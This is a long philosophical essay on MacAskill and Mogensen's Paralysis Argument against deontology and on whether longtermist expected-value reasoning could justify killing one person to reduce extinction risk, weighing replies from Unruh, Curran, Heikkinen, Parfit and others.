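In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) claim that deontologists of this kind ought to do as little as possible. They present the argument as a reductio, which discredits a set of assumptions by deriving an absurd conclusion from them. The conclusion does have a precedent in Jain ethics, where the ideal death is to sit motionless until one starves, so as to harm no living thing.

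They introduce the argument with a thought experiment called the Dice of Fortuna. You find two enchanted dice sealed in a box and don't know how many sides they have. If you shake the box and the result is below the average for those dice, somebody's life will be saved. If it is equal to the average or above it, somebody will die. You get a dollar either way. MacAskill and Mogensen think deontologists must refuse to shake the box, because the chance of saving someone doesn't make up for the chance of killing someone, and neither does the dollar. (With two ordinary dice the average is 7, and the chance of killing would be 58 per cent, which even a utilitarian would reject. If a result of exactly 7 did nothing, the chances would be equal.)

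According to MacAskill and Mogensen, driving to the supermarket is like shaking the box. Their argument has roughly these steps.

1. Almost any ordinary act changes who will exist, and so leads to many unforeseeable harms and benefits.
2. We have no more reason to expect harms than benefits.
3. If we act, we do these harms. If we stay still, we only allow whatever harms occur.
4. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it.
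5. Reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them by the same amount.
6. The unforeseeable effects are so much larger than the foreseeable ones that the foreseeable ones can't tip the balance.
7. So we should do as little as possible.

The first step relies on statistics about car crashes. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so roughly one driver in a hundred will be in a fatal accident. If a trip to the supermarket eventually causes 10,000 drivers to exist who would not otherwise have lived, about a hundred of them will be in fatal accidents. The drivers who would have existed instead would have been in about as many fatal accidents, but different people would have died.

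The fifth step is what MacAskill and Mogensen call the harm-benefit asymmetry. Their reason for thinking deontologists need it comes from Shelly Kagan's discussion of one of Foot's cases. You are driving a jeep along a narrow path to save five people from the tide, and you can reach them in time only by running over somebody on the path. Most people think you must stop. The distinction between doing and allowing explains why killing the one is worse than letting the five die. But if you drive on, you also actively save five people. A deontologist who wants to explain why this doesn't justify the killing has to say that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for benefiting them by the same amount.

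MacAskill and Mogensen argue that a deontologist can't restore the balance by giving extra weight to benefits that we bring about ourselves. Suppose you have the only vial of a drug. You can use it to save one person, or give it to someone else who will use it to save five people you can't reach. Clearly you should give it away. But if saving people yourself outweighed letting others save them by as much as killing outweighs letting die, you should keep the drug and save the one.

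They then weight each reason by its probability, as Lazar does. Suppose that the reason against killing one person is as strong as the reason to save twenty, and that a trip to the supermarket will lead to 100 later deaths and prevent 100 others. If you stay at home, the other 100 people will die instead, but you will only have allowed their deaths.

| | Drive to the supermarket | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|
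| 100 later deaths | −2,000 | −100 |
| 100 later rescues | +100 | +100 |
| Total | −1,900 | 0 |

Saving five lives can't make up a difference of 1,900 any more than buying milk can. By the Paralysis Argument, it would be wrong for the surgeon to transplant five organs even from a dead donor who had agreed to give them. The argument therefore rules out nearly everything surgeons do, as well as killing the young man. Someone sealed in a bomb shelter could be as active as he liked without affecting anyone, but he would already have affected people by buying the shelter, travelling to it and stocking it with food.

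### Whose harms are they?

Lenman, who aimed his argument from cluelessness at consequentialists, thought that an agent should ordinarily ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foresee" means here. If an effect is foreseeable only when we can be sure of it, Lenman's view permits recklessness. Another option is to call an effect foreseeable when its probability is above some cut-off. Suppose that pressing a button would give you a small benefit, with a chance just below the cut-off of killing one person. If you then learn that it might instead kill a million people, with the same probability, you obviously have to think again. The cut-off must therefore depend on how much harm is possible, and the Paralysis Argument already takes this into account by weighing harms by their probability.

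The philosopher Charlotte Unruh, who defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm, is more sympathetic to the idea that some harms are too remote to count. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020), she notes that we don't praise Tom's grandmother when Tom cleans the kitchen, though he wouldn't exist without her. She suggests that we count as doing a harm only if it follows directly from our act or we could reasonably have foreseen it. But she doesn't think this prevents paralysis. We can't foresee who will die because of a shopping trip, or when, but we can foresee that some people will. If you pour an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually turn poisonous, your ignorance of who will drink the water doesn't excuse you.

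Many of the later harms also depend on other people's choices. Warren Quinn suggested that the stricter rule against doing harm might not cover harms that are remote from our acts and more directly due to someone else's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of an arms trader who can sell weapons to a dictator. He knows the dictator will use them to murder civilians, and that a competitor will make the sale if he doesn't. It seems wrong to sell the weapons, although the murders depend on the dictator's choices and will happen anyway.

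The example shows that another person's choice doesn't always excuse us, but the arms trader knows what his customer plans to do, and a shopper has no such knowledge. One commenter on the essay *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* calls the example "close to a strawman" and raises a different objection, that other people's voluntary choices often make our own act causally irrelevant. The commenter also proposes a narrower idea of causing. When we say that carbon emissions caused a flood in Lisbon, we mean that they made such floods more likely, not just that rain would have fallen differently if history had been different. In this sense, the shopper doesn't cause the later deaths, because the trip doesn't make fatal accidents more likely.

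Another reply draws on Fiona Woollard's account, on which an agent does harm only if every link in the chain of events between the act and the harm is "substantial". This usually means that the link is a fact about what is the case, not about what is missing. A chain that runs for two centuries probably includes some insubstantial link, such as a barrier that nobody built. In answer, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a magician with an enormous box of machinery. He knows only that it has millions of parts and that if you press a button, the person in the middle of the front row will end up dead. If you press it, you surely do harm, although you know nothing about the links in the chain. The example is convincing for a victim sitting in front of you, but it is less clear whether it applies when you can't identify a victim.

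Some deontologists might say that an act can't harm people who wouldn't exist without it, because it hasn't made them worse off. But many of the victims would have existed anyway. For example, a cyclist might have existed without the act even if the driver who hits her would not. MacAskill and Mogensen expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by a trip also owes their existence to it. They add that deontologists tend to reject the view that harming someone always means making him worse off than he would otherwise have been. If a deontologist accepts that view, the total harm is much smaller, because most of the far future no longer counts, but the harms of the next few centuries could still outweigh the benefit of a bag of groceries.

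### Is sitting still a way of doing harm?

The third step of the argument assumes that a person who sits still only allows harm, which isn't always true. Suppose an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move. If you stay where you are, you kill her rather than just allow her to die.

Jonathan Bennett's theory of doing and allowing makes such cases much more common. He looked for the weakest fact about an agent's behaviour that would complete an explanation of the outcome. If this fact rules out most of the ways the agent could have moved, the agent makes the outcome happen. Otherwise, the agent allows it. In one example, Henry is in a sealed room where dust will settle and close an electric circuit, setting off a bomb that kills Bill, unless Henry moves at all. Staying still rules out nearly every way Henry could move, so by Bennett's test he makes the death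 happen. If you sat still for the rest of your life, the future that followed would likewise depend on your keeping still, so it seems you would make that future happen too.

MacAskill and Mogensen reply that you could make a whole history happen while only allowing each event in it. Suppose three events will all occur only if you sit still, but each would also occur under two thirds of your other options. By Bennett's test, you make the combination happen but only allow each event. They also doubt the test itself, because Henry, who keeps still while daydreaming, seems to let Bill die rather than kill him. In Quinn's version of the case, Henry is holding a net that will catch five falling people if he keeps still. Quinn thought Henry may keep still, although we normally may not kill one person to save five.

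MacAskill and Mogensen admit that they aren't completely confident that their argument implies we should stay still. If it doesn't, they think it probably implies something almost as unattractive, such as that we should follow every impulse and never make a plan. Unruh gives deontologists another reason not to rely on this reply. If every option involves doing harm, it seems we should choose the least harmful one, which could be as demanding as the utilitarian duties that deontologists reject.

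She also considers whether people are permitted to take risks in everyday life. Anything we use might hurt someone, so if we needed a moral justification every time we used an oven, we couldn't really call our bodies and belongings our own. This seems a good reason to allow small risks, but a permission to run a tiny risk of killing someone on the road doesn't obviously extend to an act that will almost certainly lead to deaths eventually.

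### When nobody's risk goes up

The shopping trip is as likely to help any particular person as to harm him. On the discussion page *Mogensen and MacAskill, The paralysis argument*, one reader suspected that most non-consequentialists would limit their constraints to the foreseeable effects on each person. On that view, the shopper could justify the trip to everyone in advance, because it makes nobody's prospects worse and gets him milk.

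MacAskill and Mogensen answer with a new version of Kamm's ambulance case. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance whose computer will stop it from braking for a pedestrian when braking would lead to more deaths among the patients on board than it would prevent. As in Kamm's case, the policy improves everyone's chance of survival. But no driver has to decide to run anyone over, so the policy is harder to exclude with Frick's decomposition test. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the town to buy the ambulance, even if the law requires all vehicles to drive themselves and nobody chose the computer to get around the ban on killing.

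Unruh agrees about the ambulance but thinks a deontologist can explain why shopping is different. She compares three cases. In the first, Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it is likely to fall on a car. In the second, Ann finds a rock on the rail and leaves it there. In the third, she finds a rock and replaces it with an identical one that is just as likely to fall, but probably at a different moment. If the new rock kills someone, Ann has done harm, as in the first case. But she hasn't increased the danger the drivers were already in.

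Unruh thinks everyday acts are like replacing the rock. A trip to the supermarket may cause a particular death in 200 years, but it is just as likely to prevent it. She argues that the reason against doing harm is much weaker when an act doesn't increase anyone's risk. Her later article, *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), explores the view that in such cases this reason is no stronger than the reason against allowing harm. On this view, the 100 later deaths in the table count for −100 whether you drive or stay at home. Both totals are then zero apart from the milk, so you may go shopping.

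Unruh excludes the ambulance by distinguishing a person's overall prospects from his risk of suffering a particular harm. If a company's product increases the risk of one cancer and reduces the risk of another by the same amount, our overall health prospects are unchanged, but the company has still exposed us to a greater risk of the first cancer. In her view, the special ambulance likewise makes people more likely to be run over and compensates them with better care. She would allow a town to buy an ordinary extra ambulance and train its drivers better if this left nobody more likely to be hit by an ambulance.

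This also lets a deontologist treat the dice differently from the shopping trip. The dice introduce a new way of dying and might save people from something else, whereas the trip only changes who dies in the kinds of accident that happen anyway. But this reply depends on how finely we divide kinds of harm. If all deaths count as one kind, the town may buy the special ambulance, because it lowers everyone's risk of death. If "killed by a driver who exists because of my shopping trip" is a separate kind, the trip increases people's risk of it and is wrong. Unruh's division falls between these extremes and seems natural, but without a principle to support it, a critic can say she chose it to get the right verdicts.

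Unruh also considers the objection that the shopper knows he will have killed someone, even if he can't say whom. In one example, an officer is running a mass vaccination against a dangerous disease, and some of the vials will give people the disease. Another storeroom has equally contaminated vials, and using those instead would save a little paperwork. Different people will fall ill if she switches, but nobody's risk changes, and switching seems permissible. Those who fall ill may have a claim to compensation, but Unruh thinks this is separate from whether the act was permissible. If two drivers speed equally dangerously and one of them hits someone, only that driver owes damages, but both had the same reason to slow down.

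If Unruh is right, the surgeon has to answer for some remote effects but not all, and distance in time makes no difference in itself. By operating, he raises the young man's risk of dying today from almost nothing to a certainty, so the constraint applies with full force. The operation may also lead to a war in 2150, but it is as likely to prevent one, so that possibility gives him no special reason to refuse. A fear of doctors that lasted for generations would be different, because it would make many people more likely to die of treatable diseases.

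When a harm is distant, the agent who set it in motion sometimes has time to prevent it. Philosophers call failing to prevent it "letting oneself do harm." In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh compares such cases to climate change and treats them as a special kind of allowing harm. The surgeon who poisoned his five patients last autumn is an example. If he would now be allowing their deaths, he can't defend killing the young man by saying that he would otherwise commit five more killings today.

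### Would the argument also condemn having children?

*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* challenges MacAskill and Mogensen's undefended assumption that the asymmetry between harming and benefiting is strong enough to forbid ordinary acts. Parents are partly responsible for their child's existence, and so for everything the child and its descendants do. If the asymmetry forbids driving to the supermarket because of its later harms, it should also forbid having children. Yet most deontologists who have considered the ethics of having children, many of them carefully, think it is permissible. The essay takes their agreement as evidence that the asymmetry isn't so strong.

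One might object that parents know more about their own child's prospects than about those of a stranger's child, since the parents may be healthy and well off and plan to bring the child up carefully. But according to the essay, this head start will make no difference after ten thousand years of further consequences.

Deontologists could instead accept a strong asymmetry and say that the benefits of most lives far outweigh the harms. If an act leads to fifty times as much benefit as harm, it may be permissible even if harms count twenty times as much. This reply works if an act only has to do more good than harm after weighting, but not against MacAskill and Mogensen, who compare each act with staying still. If the rescues in the table were worth 5,000 in both columns, driving would score 3,000 and staying at home 4,900, so driving would still be worse by 1,900. The reply may work better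 for having children, because a couple who have a child probably add to the number of people who enjoy these benefits, whereas a shopper mostly changes which people enjoy them.

The essay's example of a delayed robbery seems more promising. Eric is driving to rob a bank, and you unknowingly cut him off in traffic. He arrives a few minutes late, and the robbery goes slightly differently. In a sense you caused this particular robbery, but you didn't harm the victims, and you would have had no reason to keep out of Eric's way even if you had known his plans. Similarly, the stranger you delay on the way to the supermarket was going to have a child anyway, and a different child would probably have suffered and caused similar harms.

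The example is less clear if the delay means that Eric shoots a customer who would otherwise have left the bank. She is worse off because of what you did, and it no longer seems enough to say there would have been a robbery anyway. Unruh's account can explain why you still did nothing wrong. When you cut Eric off, you had no reason to think a later robbery would be more dangerous for her or anyone else.

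### Living for posterity

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer another way out of paralysis. Their argument compares small, foreseeable benefits with huge, unforeseeable harms, but some acts also aim at benefits in the far future. Someone who works to prevent an engineered pandemic might save all the generations that would otherwise never exist. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If the reason against killing one person is as strong as the reason to save twenty, a benefit of that size could outweigh five million killings.

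This would permit only acts that serve the long-run future. A person couldn't go shopping just because he was out of milk, though he could if he needed breakfast to do his work on pandemics. MacAskill and Mogensen accept that this is extraordinarily demanding. They conclude that deontologists may have to stop criticising utilitarianism for asking too much, and add that they never saw much merit in the criticism. In the version published in 2021, they still recommend this as the most promising response.

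*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* argues that this doesn't work either, because anyone who makes a long future more likely also makes a terrible long future more likely. Suppose that if humanity survives, the future will be either very good or equally bad, and that harms count twenty times as much as benefits. Prolonging it is then wrong if the chance of the bad future is more than 1 in 21, or about 4.8 per cent. MacAskill and Mogensen can't easily blame the people who run the bad future, since they rejected that excuse when deontologists offered it. The objection applies to preventing extinction but not to every way of helping later generations. One reader of the essay asked whether it would be permissible to work directly on reducing the risk of vast suffering. This seems a possible way out, because one could make a bad future less likely without making the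 future any longer.

Unruh thinks that our duties to the far future are more modest. In her view, since whatever we do will harm some later people, we have a limited obligation to help set up political and economic systems that reduce such harm. A surgeon who accepted this view could refuse to kill the young man, go on performing ordinary transplants and support such reforms, without having to justify each day's work by its effect on future generations.

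## Can the good of future people justify killing someone now?

Suppose the young man's organs contain rare cells from which a laboratory could make a treatment for a virus that may one day wipe out humanity. The laboratory can get enough cells only by killing him, and he refuses. The treatment would cut the chance of human extinction this century by one in a million. This case no longer involves the five patients, and the people who might benefit are everyone now alive and everyone who could live after them.

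### Why the far future might matter most

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill argue that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. They defend one claim about value and another about what we ought to do. The paper is also a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad.

The claim about value is that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future starts about a hundred years from now, and an option's value depends on its prospects, given what we know when we decide. Greaves and MacAskill have in mind decisions about how a society or a person should spend money that could go to any cause, and about which career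 a person should choose.

Greaves and MacAskill's case depends on how many people may still be born. If humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with ten billion lives in each century, 100 trillion more people will live. They call this their restricted estimate. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ lives, because they think we should give some probability to futures in which people settle other planets or there are conscious digital minds. Even a very small probability of such a future adds an enormous number of expected lives.

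A large future matters to our decisions only if we can affect it. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the expected effects of many decisions fade with time, but some states of the world tend to last. If humanity dies out, it will almost certainly not evolve again, and if it survives the dangers of the next century, it may continue for a very long time. Making survival slightly more likely now therefore changes the prospects of every later century.

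They compare giving out bed nets against malaria, which saves a life in the near future for about $4,000, with three ways of helping the far future.

| Expected lives saved per $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Restricted estimate (100 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 100 |
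| Bed nets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, only the work on AI does more good per dollar than the bed nets, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for its cost-effectiveness. They assume that the chance of a catastrophe from AI this century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that spending a billion dollars would remove at least one per cent of that risk. Someone who doubts these guesses and rejects the larger population estimates has little reason to accept the claim about value.

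### From what is best to what we ought to do

A person could accept all this and still deny that he must act on it. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, points out that people may have a prerogative to give their own interests more weight than those interests have from an impartial point of view. Greaves and MacAskill use a further argument to try to show that he must act.

1. When the stakes are very high, there are no serious side constraints, and personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option.
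2. The most important decisions today meet these conditions.
3. So in those decisions one ought to choose a near-best option.

If their claim about value is also true, then in these decisions one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future. But the argument does not support killing the young man, because his right not to be killed is a serious side constraint. Wilkinson likewise notes in *How to neglect the long term* that even this version of longtermism requires us to do what is best for the future only where no such constraint applies.

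According to the abstract of *Staking our future*, an earlier version of Greaves and MacAskill's argument relied on a "Stakes Principle", under which constraints tend to be insignificant when the stakes are high enough. That principle could easily have permitted the killing. Mogensen rejected it, and the 2021 argument needs only the weaker premise.

Greaves and MacAskill also ask whether their view would justify atrocities. They consider whether the guillotine was justified if the French Revolution made the world more liberal and democratic in the long run, and answer, "We do not think so." They give two reasons. First, for constraints this serious, "something closer to absolutism or near-absolutism becomes much more plausible". Second, in almost every case, some other option would do a similar amount of long-term good without violating the constraint. For example, France could have become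 a liberal democracy without the Terror.

### A killing worth 100 million expected lives

A utilitarian who rejects side constraints can't use the first of these reasons. The figures seem to favour the killing by a huge margin. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million, with 100 trillion future lives at stake, is worth

0.000001 × 100,000,000,000,000 = 100,000,000 expected lives.

Greaves and MacAskill's example uses a reduction a hundred times smaller, one millionth of one percentage point, which would save an expected million lives on the same estimate. Killing the young man takes one life, so the expected net gain is 99,999,999 lives, compared with four in Transplant. On these figures, killing him would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than one in 100 trillion.

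The young man's death has a one-in-a-million chance of saving the entire future. Otherwise, the treatment makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and he dies for nothing. A utilitarian who goes by expected value still treats this gamble as equal to saving 100 million lives for certain.

The sum is also based on the assumption that adding happy people to the world is good. Some utilitarians count only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. But extinction this century would kill people alive now. If it would kill all eight billion or so, lowering its probability by one in a million would save about 8,000 of them on average, so the killing would still save more lives than it takes.

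The future may also hold far fewer than 100 trillion lives. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, cites David Thorstad's argument that reducing the risk of extinction has far less value than longtermists suppose. This could be true if the risk stays high. If humanity had a 10 per cent chance of dying out in every century, for example, it would last about ten more centuries on average. At ten billion lives a century, that is 100 billion lives, and reducing the risk by one in a million would be worth 100,000 of them. That is a thousandth of the original figure, but still far more than the one life lost.

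### What a utilitarian can reply

According to the most promising replies, the killing might make extinction more likely. If the public found out, people might refuse vaccines and stop cooperating with health officials. Suppose the chance of exposure is 1 per cent, and exposure would raise the risk of extinction by one in 10,000. The expected increase is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million, which cancels the whole benefit. Nobody knows whether these figures are too high or too low, so a utilitarian may be clueless about whether the killing would help.

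In Transplant, a surgeon who killed one patient to save five had to be right fairly often for the expected gain to be positive. Here, he could be wrong 999 times in a thousand and still expect to save 100,000 lives, if a mistaken killing achieved nothing. His poor judgement counts decisively against him only if his mistakes do damage. If a mistake raised the risk of extinction by as much as a success lowered it, he would have to be right more than half the time.

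History suggests that such mistakes can do great damage. Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, warned in *The Hinge of History* (2021) that treating extinction as our overriding concern can make present problems seem trivial and almost anything that improves our chance of survival seem justified. He recalled that Marx's vision of a communist future gave Lenin and Stalin an excuse for their crimes, and that the Nazis killed and enslaved people for the sake of a thousand-year Reich. Singer was concerned about what other people might do with the idea, and did not accuse today's longtermists of wanting atrocities. The online essay *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, which opposes both camps, describes another critic, Phil Torres, as "horrified by the potentially abusive view of longtermism".

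The calculation gives grounds for this worry because it could justify killing far more than one person. If a reduction of one in a million is worth 100 million lives, it would justify killing any number of people below 100 million. The figures come from guesses about the distant future, so a fanatic could adjust them to suit himself and nobody alive could prove him wrong. A utilitarian therefore has a strong reason to want a rule against killing for the sake of the future, and to want people to follow it even when they calculate that killing would do more good.

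He can also use Greaves and MacAskill's second reason, that there will nearly always be another way. On their figures for AI, spending a billion dollars cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000, so $100 million would buy the same reduction as the killing. A surgeon who cares about the future should therefore raise money instead. But if he can also kill the young man, a utilitarian will add the two reductions together and prefer that he do both. The appeal to alternatives rules out the killing only where the killing would interfere with them, for example because a scandal would frighten off donors.

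Another utilitarian might refuse to let such a small probability decide the matter. Greaves and MacAskill call this worry "fanaticism" and reply that one in a million isn't very small by ordinary standards. The risk of dying while cycling 35 miles is about that size, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. They are less sure about individual donors. If $10 billion reduces the risk by one in 100,000, a gift of $10,000 reduces it by one in 100 billion, and we rarely make everyday decisions based on chances that small.

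Ignoring small probabilities also creates a problem. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, whom Greaves and MacAskill cite, imagine a series of gambles that begins with a certain, modest benefit. Each later gamble offers a much bigger benefit with a very slightly lower probability, and the last offers an enormous benefit with a tiny probability. If "better than" is transitive, anyone who prefers the first gamble to the last must deny that every gamble in the series is better than the one before it, however much the benefit grows at each step.

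These replies give utilitarians good reason to refuse in any situation they are likely to face. But if a critic stipulates that the killing will stay secret, that the figures are reliable and that nothing else would reduce the risk further, a utilitarian who sticks to maximizing expected value has to approve of the killing.

### Can a tiny chance reach a threshold?

An absolutist refuses to kill the young man whatever happens to humanity. A threshold deontologist has a harder decision, because he accepts that saving enough lives would justify a killing, and 100 million seems to be enough.

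If a threshold deontologist multiplies lives by probabilities, as Lazar suggests, the killing may meet his threshold even if he ignores future people. It would save 8,000 expected lives among people alive today, far more than a threshold of fifty. He needs future people to justify the killing only if his threshold is higher than 8,000, say a million. A deontologist who accepted MacAskill and Mogensen's way out of the Paralysis Argument is in a similar position, since he has already allowed benefits to future people to outweigh the deaths his ordinary acts may cause.

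The deontologist could say instead that a threshold counts only the lives the agent is reasonably sure of saving. Janik, who had to kill a bystander to stop nuclear devices from destroying several cities, knew that people would otherwise die. The people who want the young man's cells don't know this about those they hope to save. Many people seem to draw a similar distinction, since participants in experiments that Nelkin and colleagues describe were less willing to sacrifice people for an unlikely rescue than for a certain one. But if the deontologist ignores every chance below some level, he faces the old objections to cut-offs. He would do better to explain why a million tiny chances don't add up to one large reason.

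### Limited aggregation

Limited aggregation is an attempt to explain this. On this view, we may add up different people's claims only when each is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Ten people's claims to be saved from paralysis can together outweigh one person's claim to be saved from death, but no number of claims to be spared a headache can. The view falls between full aggregation, on which enough headaches would outweigh a death, and non-aggregation, on which we must satisfy the strongest single claim whatever the numbers.

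Curran gives the example of a runaway train. A bystander can stop the train before it kills a man on the track, but every passenger will then be late. It seems she must stop the train, however many passengers there are. Curran allows that with enough passengers it might be *better* for the man to die, but she holds that it would still be wrong to let him die, because lateness isn't relevant to death.

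She then applies the view to risk. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay for only one of two projects.

| | Treat ten patients | Fund AI security research |
|---|---|---|
| People who may benefit | 10 | 100 million |
| Each person's risk of death without the money | certain | 1 in a million |
| Each person's risk of death with it | almost none | 5 in 10 million |
| Expected lives saved | about 10 | 50 |

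A utilitarian would fund the research, but Curran thinks that someone who accepts limited aggregation must treat the patients. To decide whether a small claim is relevant to a larger one, she asks whether a person may refuse to save someone else from the larger harm in order to avoid the smaller one. A man who sees a child choking across a road must cross to help her, even at a very small risk of being killed by a car. A very small risk of death is therefore not relevant to a near-certainty of death. Each of the 100 million people has only an irrelevant claim of this kind, so their claims don't add up against those of the patients.

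This reasoning judges claims ex ante, by each person's prospects. Curran rejects the objection that, judged by outcomes, fifty people will die unless Arthur funds the research. She replies that this would be true only if the 100 million people faced independent risks. In her case, either they all die in a single catastrophe or none of them do. Arthur is almost certain that nobody else will die as a result of his treating the patients, so he can't tell them that letting them die would save fifty others.

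Extinction is also a single event, so the young man could make the same complaint. He would certainly die, each possible beneficiary would get at most an extra one-in-a-million chance of life, and his killer would be almost certain that the killing would save nobody. A threshold deontologist who accepts limited aggregation can therefore say that a million claims to be rescued from certain death might justify a killing, but that 100 trillion claims to a tiny chance of life do not.

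In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Heikkinen (2022) explains why deontologists can treat these cases differently. When one person must die to save thousands, every individual claim is equally strong, so those who limit aggregation can agree that the numbers matter. They don't agree when the high stakes consist of many weak claims. In one example, Sarah can give a million dollars either to about a thousand very poor households or to AI research with a tiny chance of benefiting an enormous number of people later. A longtermist favours the research if its expected value is higher, while a plausible view that limits aggregation favours the households.

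Heikkinen thinks claims against extinction are weak in another way. If being brought into existence benefits someone at all, it plausibly benefits them less than being freed from extreme poverty would. Preventing extinction would then resemble a charity that gives moderate benefits to a vast number of people and lets someone die for lack of money.

The argument may not extend to the young man's case. Heikkinen follows Johann Frick in judging claims ex ante, but notes Frick's warning that always putting identified people first would mean sacrificing any number of unidentified people to save one. On Frick's view, the strength of the strongest claim is only one of the things that make an act right. Heikkinen therefore assumes that the expected values of Sarah's two options do not differ overwhelmingly. In the young man's case they differ by a factor of 100 million, which someone with Frick's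 view might consider too much to ignore.

Limited aggregation also forbids too much. On this view, the loss to one identified person counts against an act whether someone kills him or only fails to pay for his treatment. If the view rules out killing the young man for a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction, it also seems to rule out spending money on that reduction when the same money could save one dying patient. Curran recognises that her argument may count against many current efforts to prevent natural disasters. She suggests there may be no consistent theory that both protects the man on the track and permits us to guard against catastrophes.

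She considers softening this result by deciding which harms are relevant before discounting them for probability. Death from a catastrophe would be relevant to death from disease, so the 100 million claims could be added up. But the same method would forbid a new flight path over a remote island with one inhabitant. Passengers' lost time isn't relevant to a death, so no amount of time saved could justify even the smallest chance of a plane falling on him.

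Greaves and MacAskill reply that we often have duties to act even when doing so doesn't improve any individual's prospects much. A Briton's decision whether to fight in the Second World War hardly affected any other person's chances, and the same is true of a decision to vote or join an important protest. In at least some such cases the person clearly has a duty, and the most natural explanation is that so much is at stake overall. They credit an anonymous referee with the best answer to these examples, which is that none of these people has to give up a chance to save many identified lives. The examples therefore support funding pandemic research with money that would otherwise go on luxuries, but not killing the young man to fund it.

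Chappell's *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity* defends Greaves and MacAskill against a different objection. Unruh argued that we have no general duty to do what is impartially best, because the duty to help others leaves us some choice about whom to help. Chappell imagines a person who could send a robot lifeguard to a drowning swimmer by pressing a button under their finger. He thinks it would be indecent to refuse because one's own cause is music. He also thinks a prerogative to favour one's own cause must give way when the choice is between supporting the arts and preventing a genocide. A person who cares equally about each individual will therefore care about the numbers. But Chappell stresses that the principle he defends applies only where there are no serious side constraints and is "compatible with outright absolutism". So even if he is right, a deontologist can still refuse to kill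 someone for the sake of future people.

### The non-identity problem

Most of the 100 million expected lives are those of people who will never exist if humanity dies out. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit raised the main difficulty about our duties to such people, which he called the non-identity problem.

Suppose a country can conserve its natural resources or use them up. If it uses them up, people will live better for two centuries and then much worse for a long time, though their lives will still be worth living. The choice also affects where people work and whom they marry, and therefore who is born. After two centuries, nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. Using up the resources therefore doesn't make the people who live with the shortages worse off, because they would not have existed otherwise. If an act can wrong someone only by making that person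 worse off, it wrongs none of them.

Parfit thought the policy was still open to serious objection, and that it made no moral difference whether the same people or different people would have lived under the alternative. He explained this with the principle that if two outcomes would contain the same number of people, the one in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. This principle concerns how good the outcomes are, so it doesn't require a victim. It doesn't cover extinction, because extinction changes how many people live.

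Extinction is more extreme than depletion. If nobody makes the treatment and humanity dies out, later generations will not be worse off, because they will not exist. Many philosophers think we have strong reason to make people happy but no comparable reason to create happy people, a view called the procreation asymmetry. If they are right, the 100 million expected lives give nobody a claim to the treatment, and only people who are alive or will be born in any case have one.

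In *Staking our future*, Mogensen argues that the non-identity problem gives plausible grounds for denying that we can soundly infer a duty to do what is best for the far future from the far future's value, at least for the kinds of improvement that Greaves and MacAskill emphasise. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same reasoning would imply that governments have no duty to future people to fight climate change, which is clearly wrong. Nearly all the expected damage from climate change will fall on people who are not yet born, and any climate policy will affect who those people are.

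Their answer is convincing about harm to people who will live through the damage, but less so about extinction. A government can have a duty not to leave the next generations in a ruined climate, whoever they turn out to be, without having a duty to ensure that as many generations as possible exist.

### Can people who don't exist yet have rights?

A person who doesn't exist can't hold a right now, but may later have one that our actions today can violate. In one of Parfit's examples, someone leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. Saying that the child had not been born when the glass was left there would be a poor defence.

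The non-identity problem makes the defence look stronger. Suppose that stopping to clear up the glass would have delayed him, and a different child would have been born as a result. James Woodward argued in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986) that an act can violate a person's rights even if it leaves him no worse off overall. He imagined an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves the man's life, but the airline has still wronged him. The wounded child could likewise have a right not to be cut by other people's rubbish, even though he would not have existed if everyone had been more careful.

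Parfit doubted that rights could solve the whole problem, because people who are glad to be alive might waive a right that had to be violated for them to exist. A defender of Woodward can answer that a person who would waive a right has not yet done so, and that nobody can get the child's consent before dropping the glass. Woodward's answer is harder to extend to people who live with depleted resources, since he would have to show that they have a right to a higher standard of living than we could leave them without causing different people to exist instead.

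In *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2024) offers a related answer. On this account, a person suffers harm if he is worse off than he was earlier or if his well-being is negative. In one example, Celia takes a medicine before she becomes pregnant, and her son Dylan is born with a painful condition. Dylan was never better off, but he suffers harm because of the state he is in. Neither condition for harm depends on how he would have fared if Celia had not taken the medicine, so it doesn't matter whether he would have existed. Unruh distinguishes suffering harm from being harmed by someone, which also depends on what caused the harm.

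Her definition covers the child who steps on the glass, since he is worse off afterwards, but not everyone whom the depletion policy affects. Someone whose well-being is always positive and never falls suffers no harm on this definition, even if people would have lived far better under the other policy. A person who never exists has no well-being, so extinction does not harm him either.

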